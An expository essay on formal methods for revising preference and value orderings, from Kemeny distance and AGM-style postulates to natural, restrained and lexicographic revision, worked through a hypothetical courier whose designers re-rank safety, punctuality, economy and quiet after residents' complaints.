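Kemeny distance is one way to measure how much a revision changes an ordering. Each ordering assigns every pair of values 1 if the first ranks above the second, 0 if they tie and −1 if the first ranks below. The distance between two orderings is the sum of the absolute differences between these numbers over all pairs. Reversing a comparison therefore adds 2, and making or breaking a tie adds 1. *Condorcet-type properties of the linear ordering problem with ties* (2026) notes that for strict rankings this is twice the Kendall tau distance, which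 counts the pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders.

Five orderings keep safety on top and put quiet above economy. The middle columns show how much each pair of values adds to the distance, and the last column shows the route the courier takes if it adds scores within a tied level.

| Order below safety | Punctuality/economy | Punctuality/quiet | Economy/quiet | Distance | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
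| punctuality ≻ quiet ≻ economy | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | A |
| punctuality ∼ quiet ≻ economy | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | B |
| quiet ≻ punctuality ∼ economy | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | B |
| quiet ≻ punctuality ≻ economy | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | B |
| quiet ≻ economy ≻ punctuality | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | B |

(Letting safety move would add 26 more orderings, none of them nearer than 4.)

The nearest ordering breaks the tie between punctuality and economy, although the residents said nothing about punctuality. If punctuality stays above quiet and quiet moves above economy, then by transitivity punctuality must rank above economy. The designers can keep the tie only by also putting quiet above punctuality, which reverses a second comparison.

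The nearest ordering also selects route A, the loud one. Before the revision, A beat B by 12 points to 11 on punctuality and economy combined. Now punctuality alone decides, and A wins by 9 to 5, so evidence in favor of quiet has increased the loud route's lead. If the designers instead keep the tie and put quiet above both values, B wins by 9 to 2.

The difference between 3 and 4 depends on treating a tie as the midpoint between two opposite rankings. If breaking a tie added t to the distance and a reversal still added 2, the first ordering in the table would be at distance 2 + t and the third at distance 4, so the first would be nearer only if t were below 2. Designers who thought hard before calling punctuality and economy equal might reasonably object to a measure that counts discarding that judgement as the smallest change.

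A weaker reading of the evidence is that quiet matters *at least as much as* economy. This admits three more orderings, in which the two tie. Now two orderings are nearest, both at distance 2:

- safety ≻ punctuality ≻ economy ∼ quiet, which selects A by 9 points to 5;
- safety ≻ punctuality ∼ economy ∼ quiet, which selects B by 20 points to 14.

The distance can't choose between them, and the choice decides which street gets the van.

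### Why nearest results come in pairs

The same problem arises without any ties. Haret and Wallner (2022), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Revising Preferences*, describe a streaming service that ranks an arthouse film above a biopic and the biopic above a comedy, a ≻ b ≻ c. The user then says that the comedy is better than the arthouse film. Three strict orders fit:

- c ≻ a ≻ b reverses two of the old comparisons;
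- b ≻ c ≻ a also reverses two;
- c ≻ b ≻ a reverses all three.

The last one looks like an overreaction, but nothing favors either of the others.

Haret and Wallner set this in a general theory. A preference statement is a list of comparisons joined by "and", and its models are the strict orders that satisfy all of them. Revising an old statement π by a new one μ produces a set of statements, which together describe the orders the agent might now have. Six postulates, adapted from the AGM theory of belief revision (after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson), restrict the result:

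1. Every order in the result satisfies μ.
2. If π and μ are compatible, the result is simply both together.
3. If μ is consistent, so is the result.
4. Only the content of the statements matters, not their wording.
5. If an order in the result of revising by μ₁ also satisfies μ₂, it is in the result of revising by μ₁ and μ₂ together.
6. If there is at least one such order, revising by both together yields no others.

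A revision method satisfies all six conditions exactly when it selects orders by closeness to π. This means that for each π, some weak order ranks all the strict orders, with the models of π and no others tied for first, and the method returns the highest-ranked strict orders that satisfy μ. Kendall tau distance gives one such weak order.

In the film example, this returns two orders, c ≻ a ≻ b and b ≻ c ≻ a. No single preference statement describes only those two, because the one comparison they share, c ≻ a, also allows c ≻ b ≻ a. This is awkward for an agent that expects more evidence, since the next revision needs a single statement to start from.

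Another distance won't help, provided it meets four conditions:

- it is symmetric;
- renaming the items doesn't change it;
- whenever Kendall tau distance puts one order strictly farther away than another, it does too;
- it depends only on the stretch where two orders differ, not on a beginning and end that they share.

Haret and Wallner prove that no such distance can always return a single statement. For three items, renaming a as c, b as a, and c as b turns the pair (abc, bca) into (cab, abc), so by the first two conditions bca and cab are equally far from abc. By the third, both are nearer to abc than cba is, so the two results always tie. The fourth condition extends the argument to longer lists.

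One measure that avoids this problem is the "drastic" distance, which counts all orders other than the original as equally far from it. Revising with it returns the single statement c ≻ a, but loses everything the service knew about the biopic. Haret and Wallner conjecture that, for any number of items, only this distance always returns a single statement.

### Ranking the comparisons themselves

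Their repair requires more information about the old ordering. The agent must also rank the comparisons between neighboring values by how firmly it holds them. Suppose its ordering is a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d, and it holds a ≻ b most firmly, then b ≻ c, then c ≻ d. When it learns c ≻ a, it proceeds as follows.

1. It starts with c ≻ a and every old comparison that forms no cycle with the evidence. These are a ≻ d, b ≻ d and c ≻ d.
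2. It adds a ≻ b, which gives c ≻ a ≻ b, with d below all three.
3. It tries b ≻ c, finds that this would create a cycle, and skips it.
4. It tries c ≻ d, which is already there.

The result is c ≻ a ≻ b ≻ d. If the agent held b ≻ c more firmly than a ≻ b, the result would be b ≻ c ≻ a ≻ d. When a single new comparison forms a cycle with part of the old ranking, the agent drops whichever old comparison in the cycle it holds least firmly.

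Four postulates describe this kind of revision. If the evidence is consistent, the new order must follow entirely from the evidence and some of the old comparisons. This excludes c ≻ b ≻ a ≻ d, because c ≻ b and b ≻ a come from neither the evidence nor the old order. Inconsistent evidence leaves the order unchanged, and the wording of the evidence doesn't affect the result. Finally, if the result of revising by μ₁ is compatible with μ₂, revising by both together gives the same result.

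By the representation theorem, a way of revising satisfies these four postulates exactly when some strict ranking of the adjacent comparisons generates it. The proof includes a way to recover the ranking from the agent's behavior. To find out whether the agent holds a ≻ b or c ≻ d more firmly, we can give it the evidence b ≻ c and d ≻ a. The four comparisons form a cycle in which the agent can give up only a ≻ b or c ≻ d, and the one it keeps is the one it holds more firmly.

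Haret and Wallner argue that the procedure always ends with a complete order, but their proof has a gap, and the procedure can fail when the evidence contains several comparisons. Suppose an agent revises a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d by c ≻ a and d ≻ b together, with the same ranking of firmness. Every old comparison now lies on a cycle, so the agent starts with only the two new ones. It adds a ≻ b, skips b ≻ c and adds c ≻ d. That puts c first and b last but leaves a and d unranked. The old ordering contained a ≻ d, but the procedure tests only adjacent comparisons. A final pass through the remaining old comparisons would fix this case. The failure can't occur with a single new comparison, because removing one comparison from a cycle always leaves a chain.

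A bigger limitation for the courier is that the theory covers only strict orders, so the designers would have to break the tie between punctuality and economy before using it. If they wrote punctuality ≻ economy, the revision would swap economy and quiet, and the courier would take A. If they wrote economy ≻ punctuality, the result would depend on whether they held that invented comparison more firmly than punctuality ≻ quiet.

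The picture of the ring still helps. Half of the tie, the judgement that economy matters at least as much as punctuality, closes a ring:

quiet ≻ economy ≽ punctuality ≻ quiet.

The designers can't cut the first link because it is the new evidence. Cutting the second, that economy matters as much as punctuality, gives punctuality ≻ quiet ≻ economy. Cutting the third, that punctuality matters more than quiet, gives quiet ≻ punctuality ∼ economy. So they need to decide which of these two links they are surer of. The representation theorem doesn't cover this extension, but this is still a good question for them to answer.

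The history of the ordering may show whether to drop the tie between punctuality and economy or the judgment that punctuality ≻ quiet. If the designers compared only punctuality with economy and economy with quiet, they inferred punctuality ≻ quiet partly from economy ≻ quiet. The residents have just refuted economy ≻ quiet, so there is no reason to keep the inference. If the designers compared punctuality with quiet directly, and wrote the tie because nobody had an opinion, the tie should go. These cases can be distinguished only if the ordering records which comparisons people made and which ones follow by transitivity.

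### Marking the value that moves

Hansson's 1995 account instead includes the missing information in the evidence. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the mustard example, the old ranking is A ≻ B ≻ C and the new preference is C ≻ A. If the evidence also specifies that only C moves, the new ranking is C ≻ A ≻ B.

Formally, the input marks a set of items. As Grüne-Yanoff defines the rule, it first selects the candidate revisions that least change the comparisons among *unmarked* items. If several tie, it selects those with the least total change. Hansson allows different measures of change, and counting the pairs in which the relation ≽ differs gives the same numbers as Kemeny distance.

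For the courier, the mark decides everything:

| Marked values | What the rule tries to keep first | Result below safety | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| quiet | the tie between punctuality and economy | quiet ≻ punctuality ∼ economy | B |
| economy | punctuality ≻ quiet | punctuality ≻ quiet ≻ economy | A |
| quiet and economy | only safety ≻ punctuality | punctuality ≻ quiet ≻ economy | A |

The comparison quiet ≻ economy is the same in all three rows, but the rows differ in whether the residents have shown that quiet matters more than the designers thought or that economy matters less. The residents complained about noise and offered to pay for a quieter van, so marking quiet alone seems right. If the evidence had been that the operator no longer needed to save money, the designers should have marked economy. A log that stores only the comparison omits whether quiet rose or economy fell.

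### Revising an ordering with gaps

There would be much less to dispute if punctuality and economy were unranked instead of tied. Chomicki and Song (2005), in *Monotonic and Nonmonotonic Preference Revision*, study revision for database searches that return every item to which no other is preferred. In their example, a buyer prefers newer cars within each make, and the search returns a 2002 VW and a 1997 Kia. The buyer doesn't want the Kia, so they add a preference for VWs over other makes of the same year. A 1997 VW in the database is now preferred to the Kia, and the search returns only the 2002 VW. This revision is a refinement because no old preference has to be removed.

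When old and new preferences conflict, Chomicki and Song use an overriding revision. It takes all the new comparisons, keeps the old comparison for every pair that the new ones don't rank, and adds whatever follows by transitivity. If this creates no cycle, the result is the unique least change of its kind. Start the courier with safety above punctuality and economy, both of these above quiet, and a gap between them. After quiet ≻ economy, the rule gives

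safety ≻ punctuality ≻ quiet ≻ economy.

Kemeny distance selected the same ordering, but it is easier to defend here because the designers give up only the judgement that the residents contradicted. The new comparison, punctuality ≻ economy, covers a pair on which the designers had no view. Chomicki and Song count two items as indifferent whenever neither is preferred, so their rule would give the same result if the designers had judged the two values tied, and it would then discard that judgement.

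An overriding revision doesn't always exist. If the ranking is a ≻ b ≻ c and the evidence is c ≻ a, the revision would have to contain a ≻ b, b ≻ c and c ≻ a, which form a cycle. Chomicki and Song call this a hidden conflict. The user can remove it by adding to the evidence either c ≻ b, which overrides b ≻ c, or b ≻ a, which overrides a ≻ b.

If both the old ordering and the evidence are weak orders, an overriding revision always exists and is itself a weak order. But "quiet ≻ economy" isn't a weak order of the courier's four values until someone also places safety and punctuality. If the designers write the evidence as {safety, quiet} above {punctuality, economy}, the old ordering ranks the values within each set, and the result is safety ≻ quiet ≻ punctuality ∼ economy. If they write {safety, punctuality, quiet} above {economy}, the result is safety ≻ punctuality ≻ quiet ≻ economy. The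 rule gives a definite result in each case, but the designers make the disputed choice when they write down the evidence.

A revision can violate the sixth postulate when the closeness ranking it uses has gaps. Suppose the evidence allows three candidate orderings, X, Y and Z, where Y is closer than Z and X can't be compared with either. No candidate is closer than X or Y, so the result contains both. Further evidence then rules out Y. The sixth postulate requires that only X remain, but no remaining candidate is closer than Z, so the result now includes Z as well. *Revision of Partially Ordered Information* (2005) finds that the standard postulates suit only some partially ordered information, and replaces them with a new set that has its own representation theorem. *Revising Partially Ordered Beliefs*, by Benferhat, Lagrue and Papini, develops two methods of revision for partial preorders,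 both adapted from methods for total ones. These papers concern rankings of possible situations by plausibility, not rankings of values, but the structure is the same.

The residents' answers might also cast doubt on economy ≻ quiet without establishing the opposite. The right change is then a contraction, which removes the comparison and leaves the two values uncompared. Removing one comparison can require removing others. An agent with a ≻ b ≻ c can't give up a ≻ c and keep both a ≻ b and b ≻ c, because those two together imply a ≻ c. Mindolin and Chomicki give algorithms for contractions that are as small as possible while preserving comparisons the user has chosen to keep.

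### Protecting comparisons between options

Ertemel (2026), in *Directional Revision under Two-Horizon Deliberation*, derives protected comparisons from the direction of the change, so nobody has to choose them. The model ranks a person's options separately on two kinds of consequence, and both rankings stay fixed. In one example, a household can replace a working car with a more comfortable one or keep it and give more to charity. Something then prompts the household to think harder about the second kind of consequence, without changing any facts. The household may not change its choice, but if it reverses its preference between two options, the newly preferred one must be strictly better on the second kind of consequence.

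An old preference for x over y is protected if x is at least as good as y on the emphasized consequence. Ertemel proves that the permissible new rankings are exactly the strict orders that keep every protected preference. If the emphasized ranking has no ties, these are also the orders that lie between the old ranking and the emphasized one, meaning that each order's Kendall distances to those two rankings add up to the distance between them.

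In the courier's case, one ranking orders the routes by safety and then by punctuality and economy combined, and the other orders them by quiet. The old ranking was A ≻ B ≻ C, and the routes' quiet scores are 2, 9 and 9. A's position above B and C is unprotected because A is louder than both. B's position above C is protected because they are equally quiet. The new ranking can be ABC, BAC or BCA, so C can't come first. If the courier started taking C, the designers would know that something other than the importance of quiet had changed.

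This gives a test for the five candidate value orderings, and the nearest one fails it badly. Consider two more routes:

| Route | Safety | Punctuality | Economy | Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 8 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| G | 8 | 6 | 6 | 9 |

Under the old ordering, the courier takes G, which scores 12 points to F's 10 on the middle level. Under the new ordering, safety ≻ punctuality ≻ quiet ≻ economy, it takes F, which is one point more punctual. The smallest possible change to the courier's values therefore moves it from a quiet route to a loud one, even though it made the change because it learned that quiet matters more than it thought.

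Of the five orderings, only safety ≻ quiet ≻ punctuality ∼ economy never reverses a preference for a route that is at least as quiet as the alternative. Suppose x used to beat y and is at least as quiet. If safety decided between them before, it still does. Otherwise they are equally safe, and if x is quieter, it wins on the new second level. If they are also equally quiet, x must have won on punctuality and economy combined, and that sum decides again. The other four orderings all change how punctuality trades against economy, so each can reverse the ranking of two equally quiet routes.

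Under the weaker reading, the test also separates the two nearest orderings. With punctuality, economy and quiet all tied, a route that was ahead before and is at least as quiet still has the higher total. With punctuality alone in second place, the courier again switches from G to F. So both readings lead to an ordering that keeps the tie and selects route B. The argument assumes that the courier adds scores within a level and that the evidence concerns only the importance of quiet. Both assumptions hold here, and they support B more strongly than the one-point difference in distance supports A.

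### Whether least change is a sound aim

Grüne-Yanoff defends a principle of conservatism. Someone who prefers A to B is justified in keeping that preference as long as it fits their other preferences and they have no reasons against it that are at least as good as their reasons for it. Grüne-Yanoff gives three grounds for this. Revising preferences takes effort, both to work out what has to change and to give up old preferences, which is hard in cases such as addiction. Preferences also store the results of past reasoning that people may have forgotten. Finally, long-term plans and a person's sense of identity depend on preferences that don't change without cause.

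The first reason hardly applies to the courier, because a program can compare every ordering of four values almost instantly and has no cravings to overcome. The other two apply better. The designers may have weighed punctuality against economy carefully and kept no notes, and customers plan around what the courier usually does. But these are reasons to keep considered judgements and predictable behavior, and the number of changed pairs is a crude measure of how well a revision keeps either. The nearest ordering discards the designers' most deliberate judgement, and it is only one point closer than an ordering that keeps it.

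Changes can also be counted in more than one way. Suppose an agent with the ordering A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D comes to prefer C to A. Moving A to the bottom reverses three comparisons and moving it just below C reverses only two, though each changes the position of one item. Grüne-Yanoff compares three measures, which count changed comparisons, items with new scores, and the total shift in scores. Which revisions are smallest depends on the measure. He prefers to count comparisons because he thinks how burdensome a revision is depends mainly on how many of them change. For the courier, counting the values that move would produce a draw between moving economy to the bottom, which gives the ordering that selects A, and moving quiet up to second place, which gives the one that keeps the tie.

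The theory of belief gives some support for least change. According to *Bayesian update rules and minimal-change preference revision*, Bayesian conditioning, the standard rule for updating probabilities, follows from minimal-change constraints on preferences under suitable conditions when the agent has precise probabilities. A related article, *Preference revision and Bayesian updating*, lets an agent treat its more trusted preferences as anchors during a revision, much as Haret and Wallner rank comparisons by firmness. But both articles are about how preferences should change when an agent learns that an event has occurred. The residents have instead corrected a priority, so the agreement with Bayes's rule doesn't show that their correction should change as few pairs as possible.

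Grüne-Yanoff accepts that what he calls defeaters can override conservatism. In the example of the diner who came to prefer Chinese food to Afghan, with Bangladeshi in between, the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants might both have a Pakistani chef. The change of mind about one would then be a reason to reconsider the other, and reversing all three comparisons may be sensible. He concedes that Hansson's model cannot easily express a condition such as "if this preference changes, that one must too".

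The courier's tie between punctuality and economy may involve a defeater of this kind. Suppose the designers ranked the two equal because both serve the operator's business, while quiet serves people who never ordered a parcel. Residents who show that quiet outranks economy have then given some reason to think it outranks punctuality too. If the designers had unrelated reasons for placing the two values where they did, the evidence about economy is only weak evidence about punctuality.

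The designers can also ask the residents to compare punctuality with quiet. If the residents rank punctuality higher, only the first of the five orderings remains, and the courier keeps taking route A, now based on their ranking. If they rank quiet equal to or above punctuality, the courier takes route B under every remaining ordering.

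## Revising a whole ordering many times over

The courier's designers will hear from the residents again, and each time they must revise the ordering that the previous round produced. If a method returns two equally near orderings, or an incomplete one, they have no single complete ordering to start from. Logicians have therefore studied operators that take a weak order and a proposition A and return exactly one weak order, so that the operators can be applied repeatedly.

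These orderings usually rank possible states, such as "the parcel arrives late and the street stays quiet". A statement A is true in some states (the A-states) and false in the others. The revision operators come from the study of belief, where the ordering ranks states by plausibility and an agent believes whatever holds in all the most plausible ones. Under the AGM postulates, when the agent learns A, its most plausible states become those that were the most plausible A-states before. Booth and Meyer (2011) point out in *How to Revise a Total Preorder* that this determines the top level of the new ordering but leaves the rest open, although the next revision will depend on the rest.

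### Using these operators for preference

The mathematics is the same whatever the ordering measures. Van Benthem's *For Better or for Worse* (2008) uses the same models for "at least as plausible" and "at least as good", while noting that the two orderings differ except in extreme wishful thinking. To use the operators for preference, the designers must assume that the input is a judgement that A is good, or an instruction to bring A about, and that the agent accepts it. News that A is *true* belongs in the plausibility ordering, since learning that a street is loud shouldn't make the agent prefer loud streets. The designers must also want the best states to satisfy A after the revision, because all the standard operators guarantee this.

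Van Benthem and Liu (2007), in *Dynamic logic of preference upgrade*, distinguish suggestions from commands. Suppose a dispatcher suggests the back road. The courier then deletes every judgement that a motorway state is at least as good as a back-road state. If two such states were tied, the back-road state now ranks higher. If the motorway state ranked higher, the two can no longer be compared. Two opposite suggestions, one after the other, also leave the states incomparable, so an agent that follows suggestions may not keep a weak order.

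A command adds the judgement that every back-road state is at least as good as every motorway state. Adding this to the old ordering can break transitivity. Suppose the courier ranks a fast motorway trip c above an early back-road trip a, and a above a late back-road trip b. The command adds b ≽ c, and the courier still holds c ≽ a, so transitivity would require b ≽ a, which contradicts a ≻ b. Van Benthem and Liu also define a more drastic change that avoids this problem. It puts every state that satisfies the command strictly above every other state and keeps the old order within each group. Researchers who study belief call this lexicographic revision.

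### Natural, restrained and lexicographic revision

Three operators dominate the literature. Each moves the best A-states to the top, and they differ in how they treat the rest:

- **Natural revision** leaves the order of all the other states as it was.
- **Restrained revision** keeps every strict comparison among the other states, but breaks their ties in favor of A.
- **Lexicographic revision** puts all A-states above all the others, and keeps the old order within each group.

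A courier likes early deliveries and has never cared about noise. Let delivery w be early and loud, y on time and quiet, x late and loud, and z late and quiet. The courier now accepts that quiet is good, so y and z are the A-states.

| Ordering | Result |
|---|---|
| Before | w ≻ y ≻ x ∼ z |
| Natural | y ≻ w ≻ x ∼ z |
| Restrained | y ≻ w ≻ z ≻ x |
| Lexicographic | y ≻ z ≻ w ≻ x |

All three satisfy four conditions that Darwiche and Pearl proposed in 1997:

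1. Two A-states keep their old order.
2. Two states without A keep their old order.
3. An A-state that ranked above a state without A still does.
4. An A-state that ranked at least as high as a state without A still does.

When applied to preferences, these conditions make sense if the value of quiet doesn't depend on the other values. Learning that quiet is good gives the courier no reason to reorder two equally quiet deliveries, or to demote a quiet one below a loud one. Ertemel's protected comparisons rest on the same idea. The first two conditions would be too strict if quiet mattered less on emergency runs, for example.

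The conditions allow natural revision to leave x and z tied, which is odd for a courier that has just accepted that quiet is good. Booth and Chandler (2018), in *On Strengthening the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, assume a stronger condition, which others call Independence. Under this condition, an A-state that ranked at least as high as a state without A must rank strictly higher after the revision. Restrained and lexicographic revision satisfy Independence, but natural revision doesn't.

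### Why there are only three

Chandler and Booth (2019) prove in *Elementary Iterated Revision and the Levi Identity* that these are the only operators that satisfy the AGM postulates, the Darwiche–Pearl conditions and three further requirements modelled on social choice theory. Under the first two, which are independence requirements, the new order of a pair of states may depend only on their old order and on which of them satisfy A, unless one of them is among the best A-states. The third, neutrality, forbids treating a state differently because of anything else that is true in it.

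These requirements leave the operator few options, as a sketch of the argument shows. Take an A-state a that isn't among the best A-states, and a state n without A. If a ranked above n, it stays there. If they tied, a can stay level or move ahead. If a ranked below n, it can stay below, draw level or move ahead. The operator must treat all such pairs alike, so it makes one choice for ties and one for lower-ranked A-states, which gives six combinations.

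Three of these combinations fail when there are enough states. Two of them always bring lower-ranked A-states level with n, so two A-states of different rank would both tie with n, and therefore with each other. The third keeps A-states tied with n level but moves lower ones ahead, so a lower A-state would overtake a higher one, which violates the first Darwiche–Pearl condition. The remaining combinations are the three operators.

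Chandler and Booth show that without the exception for the best A-states, the first independence requirement would allow only lexicographic revision. An A-state has to jump over n whenever it is among the best A-states, so the requirement would then force it to jump over n every time.

These requirements are harder to defend for values than for beliefs. The courier's designers want to treat safety specially, which neutrality rules out. Independence also means that an operator's result cannot depend on distance, so an A-state just below n is treated the same as one far below it. A reviser who learns that quiet matters *somewhat* more therefore cannot reflect that degree in the new ranking.

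### Moving a value too far or not at all

The courier's four values, each met or not, give 16 kinds of delivery. Suppose the designers revise the ordering of these kinds by "quiet". The best quiet delivery, which is also safe, punctual and economical, already ranks first, so natural revision changes nothing. Restrained revision also changes nothing, because no quiet delivery is tied with a loud one. Lexicographic revision puts all eight quiet kinds above all eight loud ones, so a quiet delivery that injures a cyclist, arrives late and wastes fuel ranks above a loud one that is safe, punctual and economical.

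When the designers raised quiet above economy, the best resulting ordering was safety ≻ quiet ≻ punctuality ∼ economy. The revision that produces it satisfies all four Darwiche–Pearl conditions, but Chandler and Booth's requirements exclude it. Under this ordering, a safe, quiet delivery moves above a safe, loud one that is more punctual and cheaper, while an unsafe, quiet delivery stays below that loud one. Both quiet deliveries started below the loud one, so an operator that can't use information about safety must treat them alike.

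The designers could apply the operators to the ranking of values directly, with values in place of states and a set of values in place of A. (This changes what the ordering means. Van Benthem points out that a priority order needn't be a preference: someone can consider a car's safety more essential than its design without "preferring" safety to design.) If the input is {quiet}, its only member goes to the top under all three operators:

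quiet ≻ safety ≻ punctuality ∼ economy.

This overstates the evidence, which was that quiet matters more than the designers assumed. With the input {safety, quiet}, lexicographic revision gives safety ≻ quiet ≻ punctuality ∼ economy. Natural and restrained revision again change nothing, because safety is already first and quiet isn't tied with anything. So lexicographic revision gives the designers the ordering they want only if they already know which values should stay above quiet and include them in the input.

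### When the sequence matters

They could also revise by {quiet} and then by {safety}. The first step moves quiet to the top, and the second puts safety above it. In the opposite sequence, quiet ends up above safety. The same two pieces of evidence therefore lead to different orderings, because each revision puts the latest evidence on top.

This suits a dispatcher who has changed their mind, but not two surveys about lasting priorities, because the result would depend on which survey the designers read first. Applying any of the three operators twice in a row with the same input also has the same effect as applying it once, so ten surveys in favor of quiet would count as one unless the designers weigh the amount of evidence separately.

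With natural revision, a later input can also undo an earlier one on a different subject. In an example from *Natural revision is contingently-conditionalized revision* (Liberatore, 2023), Bruno's cat escapes at a railway station. He believes it is outside, then hears meowing from under a pickup truck. A station employee phones to say that the cat is in one of the station rooms. Bruno should stop believing that the cat is outside but still believe that he heard meowing. Natural revision drops both beliefs. When Bruno heard the meowing, natural revision moved only the best state with meowing to the top, and in that state the cat was outside. The states with the cat inside are still tied, whether or not they include meowing.

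In a second version, Bruno sees what looks like a cat under the pickup but hears nothing. When he learns that his own cat is inside, he should become less confident that what he saw was a cat, and this time natural revision gives the right answer. Liberatore concludes that natural revision accepts new information only under current conditions. For the courier, natural revision would suit a request to keep the noise down tonight, but not the residents' settled view about noise.

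So using one operator for every occasion may be a mistake. Liberatore (2021), in *On Mixed Iterated Revisions*, argues that no operator is best and that a sequence of changes should mix operators according to the kind of information that arrives. The designers then have to record whether each input was a temporary request or a lasting judgement, because the proposition "quiet" is the same in both cases.

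### Making two values equal

The three operators can break ties but not create them. Natural and restrained revision move the best A-states strictly above all other states and keep every strict comparison among the rest. Lexicographic revision ranks every A-state strictly above every non-A-state and keeps the order within each group. So an agent that uses only these operators will never have more ties than it started with, even if it learns that two things matter equally.

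Contraction can create ties. In belief revision, an agent contracts by A when it stops believing A without coming to believe the opposite, so some state where A is false has to join the top level. Suppose the courier ranks deliveries, from best to worst, as punctual and quiet, punctual and loud, late and quiet, and late and loud. It then stops insisting on punctuality.

| Contraction by "punctual" | Result |
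|---|---|
| Natural | punctual quiet ∼ late quiet ≻ punctual loud ≻ late loud |
| Moderate | punctual quiet ∼ late quiet ≻ late loud ≻ punctual loud |
| Severe | punctual quiet ∼ punctual loud ∼ late quiet ≻ late loud |

Natural contraction raises the best late delivery to the top level and leaves the rest of the ordering unchanged. Moderate contraction does this too, and then puts the remaining late deliveries above the remaining punctual ones. Souza, Moreira and colleagues (2016) define both for preference orderings in *Priorities and Preferences*, using an example with the same structure. Severe contraction, which Liberatore describes, merges every level from the top down to the first that contains a late delivery.

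None of the results in the table fits someone who has stopped caring about punctuality. Such a person would rank the two quiet deliveries equally, and the two loud ones equally but below the quiet ones. Moderate contraction gives the worst result, because it makes the courier prefer a late, loud delivery to a punctual, loud one. That ordering may be reasonable if it describes how readily someone would believe that a parcel is late, but as a preference it amounts to liking lateness.

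Contraction also works from the top of the ordering, while the courier's tie belongs in the middle. Suppose the residents now judge that quiet matters exactly as much as punctuality and economy. Applied to the values, the severe merge down to quiet puts all four on one level, safety included. A lexicographic revision by {safety} then gives

safety ≻ punctuality ∼ economy ∼ quiet.

This is the right ordering, though the courier shouldn't make any deliveries between the two steps.

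A tie produced this way can mean that the agent has withdrawn a judgement or that it has judged the values equal. Contraction was designed for the first case, but the residents are in the second. A weak order must compare every pair of values, so it records both cases as ties. In Liberatore's example of the second case, which concerns beliefs, a truck full of parrots crashes nearby, and an exotic red bird becomes as likely a sight as a local one. However, severe operations used on their own would keep merging levels until the ordering distinguished very little.

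Removing comparisons can also take a lot of computation if the agent stores them individually. In *Efficient minimal preference change*, Alechina, Liu and Logan give a linear-time algorithm for removing a single preference with the least change, and prove that removing a set of preferences with the least change is NP-hard. The difference hardly matters with four values, but could matter with thousands of options.

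### Revising by a whole ranking

Residents who answer a survey often rank several values at once, so the input can be a weak order too. Meng, Long and colleagues (2025), in *On Definite Iterated Belief Revision with Belief Algebras*, start from three conditions:

1. The result is a weak order.
2. Every strict comparison in the new ranking holds in the result.
3. If the new ranking ties two items, the result ranks one above the other exactly when the old ordering did.

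Exactly one operator satisfies these conditions. It compares items by the new ranking and uses the old one only to break ties. Benferhat and colleagues had already studied this operator in 2000. If the old ranking is a ∼ b ≻ c ∼ d and the new one is b ∼ d ≻ a ∼ c, the result is b ≻ d ≻ a ≻ c. Lexicographic revision by A is the special case in which the new ranking has two levels, with the A-states on top.

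The third condition treats a tie in the input as having no opinion. If the residents return safety ≻ punctuality ∼ economy ∼ quiet, the courier's ordering stays the same, because safety was already first and the old ordering breaks the residents' tie by putting quiet last again. This would be the right response to residents who had no opinion about the last three values, but it ignores the judgment of residents who compared them carefully and found them equal. To record that judgment, the designers would have to merge the levels first or replace the old ranking with the new one.

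Repeated surveys make the problem worse. After several rounds, the latest survey sets the order, the one before it breaks any remaining ties, and so on. A single survey that ranks all the values without ties erases every earlier ranking. But surveys that tie punctuality, economy and quiet leave the old comparisons among those three intact, no matter how many surveys there are.

Meng and colleagues extend the operator to incomplete rankings by using belief algebras, which compare sets of states. An algebra can rank one set above another without ranking their individual members. Every algebra has a unique "backbone", a division of the states into ranked levels, and this backbone determines a weak order. To revise one algebra by another:

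1. replace both algebras by the weak orders that their backbones determine;
2. revise the old weak order by the new one, as above;
3. keep the comparisons from the two original algebras that agree with the result, and add whatever follows from them.

The postulates behind this procedure require the result to contain all the new information, to draw only on the two algebras, and to keep as much of the old algebra as the revised weak order allows. Meng and colleagues prove that only one result satisfies them. They want a unique result so that several agents managing a city's traffic, for example, will still agree after revising if they start with the same beliefs and receive the same news.

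Suppose the courier prefers fast deliveries to slow ones and is indifferent to noise. The evidence ranks the two quiet kinds, as a set, above the two loud kinds. After the algebraic revision, a fast, quiet delivery ranks above all the others, and a fast, loud one still ranks above a slow, loud one. The slow, quiet delivery is not ranked against either loud one, whereas lexicographic revision would have put it above both. Leaving it unranked against the fast, loud delivery seems right, but the revised ordering also lacks a preference for a slow, quiet delivery over a slow, loud one. If the residents meant that quiet is better at any given speed, the designers have to enter that comparison separately.

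### Deciding in advance how far a value can rise

Booth and Meyer add information to the ordering to control how much new evidence can change it. They give each item x two places on a common scale, x⁺ for favorable circumstances and x⁻ for unfavorable ones. *A Bad Day Surfing is Better than a Good Day Working*, the title of an earlier version by Booth, Meyer and Wong, is an example of a comparison on this scale. The favorable places must follow the old ordering among themselves, as must the unfavorable places, and each item's favorable place must rank above its unfavorable one. When evidence in favor of A arrives, the new ordering ranks the items in A by their favorable places and all the others by their unfavorable ones.

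Here are some possible places for the courier's values, with lower numbers ranking higher.

| | Safety | Punctuality and economy | Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Unfavorable | 2 | 4 | 5 |

Evidence for quiet puts it at 4. Safety goes to 2, and punctuality and economy go to 4, so the result is safety ≻ punctuality ∼ economy ∼ quiet. This step raises quiet by one level and creates a tie, which none of the three standard operators could do. If every favorable place ranked above every unfavorable one, the same method would give lexicographic revision, and quiet would go to the top.

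The method no longer guarantees that A holds in all the best states, which is a drawback for revising beliefs but an advantage here. Booth and Chandler restore the guarantee by applying natural revision as a final step, which would put quiet back at the top of the courier's ranking.

Under one of the properties that characterize Booth and Meyer's operators, if evidence that favors x over y still leaves x below y, then no evidence can raise x above y. Booth and Chandler argue that this is too strong for beliefs when agents always accept what they learn. Suppose you hear that someone is a professional archer, and then that she missed a target from five yards. You may conclude that she isn't a professional. But if you had first heard that she was a professional without her glasses, you might still believe it after the miss. More specific evidence can therefore succeed where the general claim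 failed. The courier's designers may still welcome the property, because it means no single report about noise could ever put quiet above safety.

After the first revision, the places in the table no longer match the ordering, so the designers need new places. Booth and Meyer acknowledge that this brings back the problem of repeated revision "one level up". They propose properties that a rule for updating the places should have, and construct a rule with all of them.

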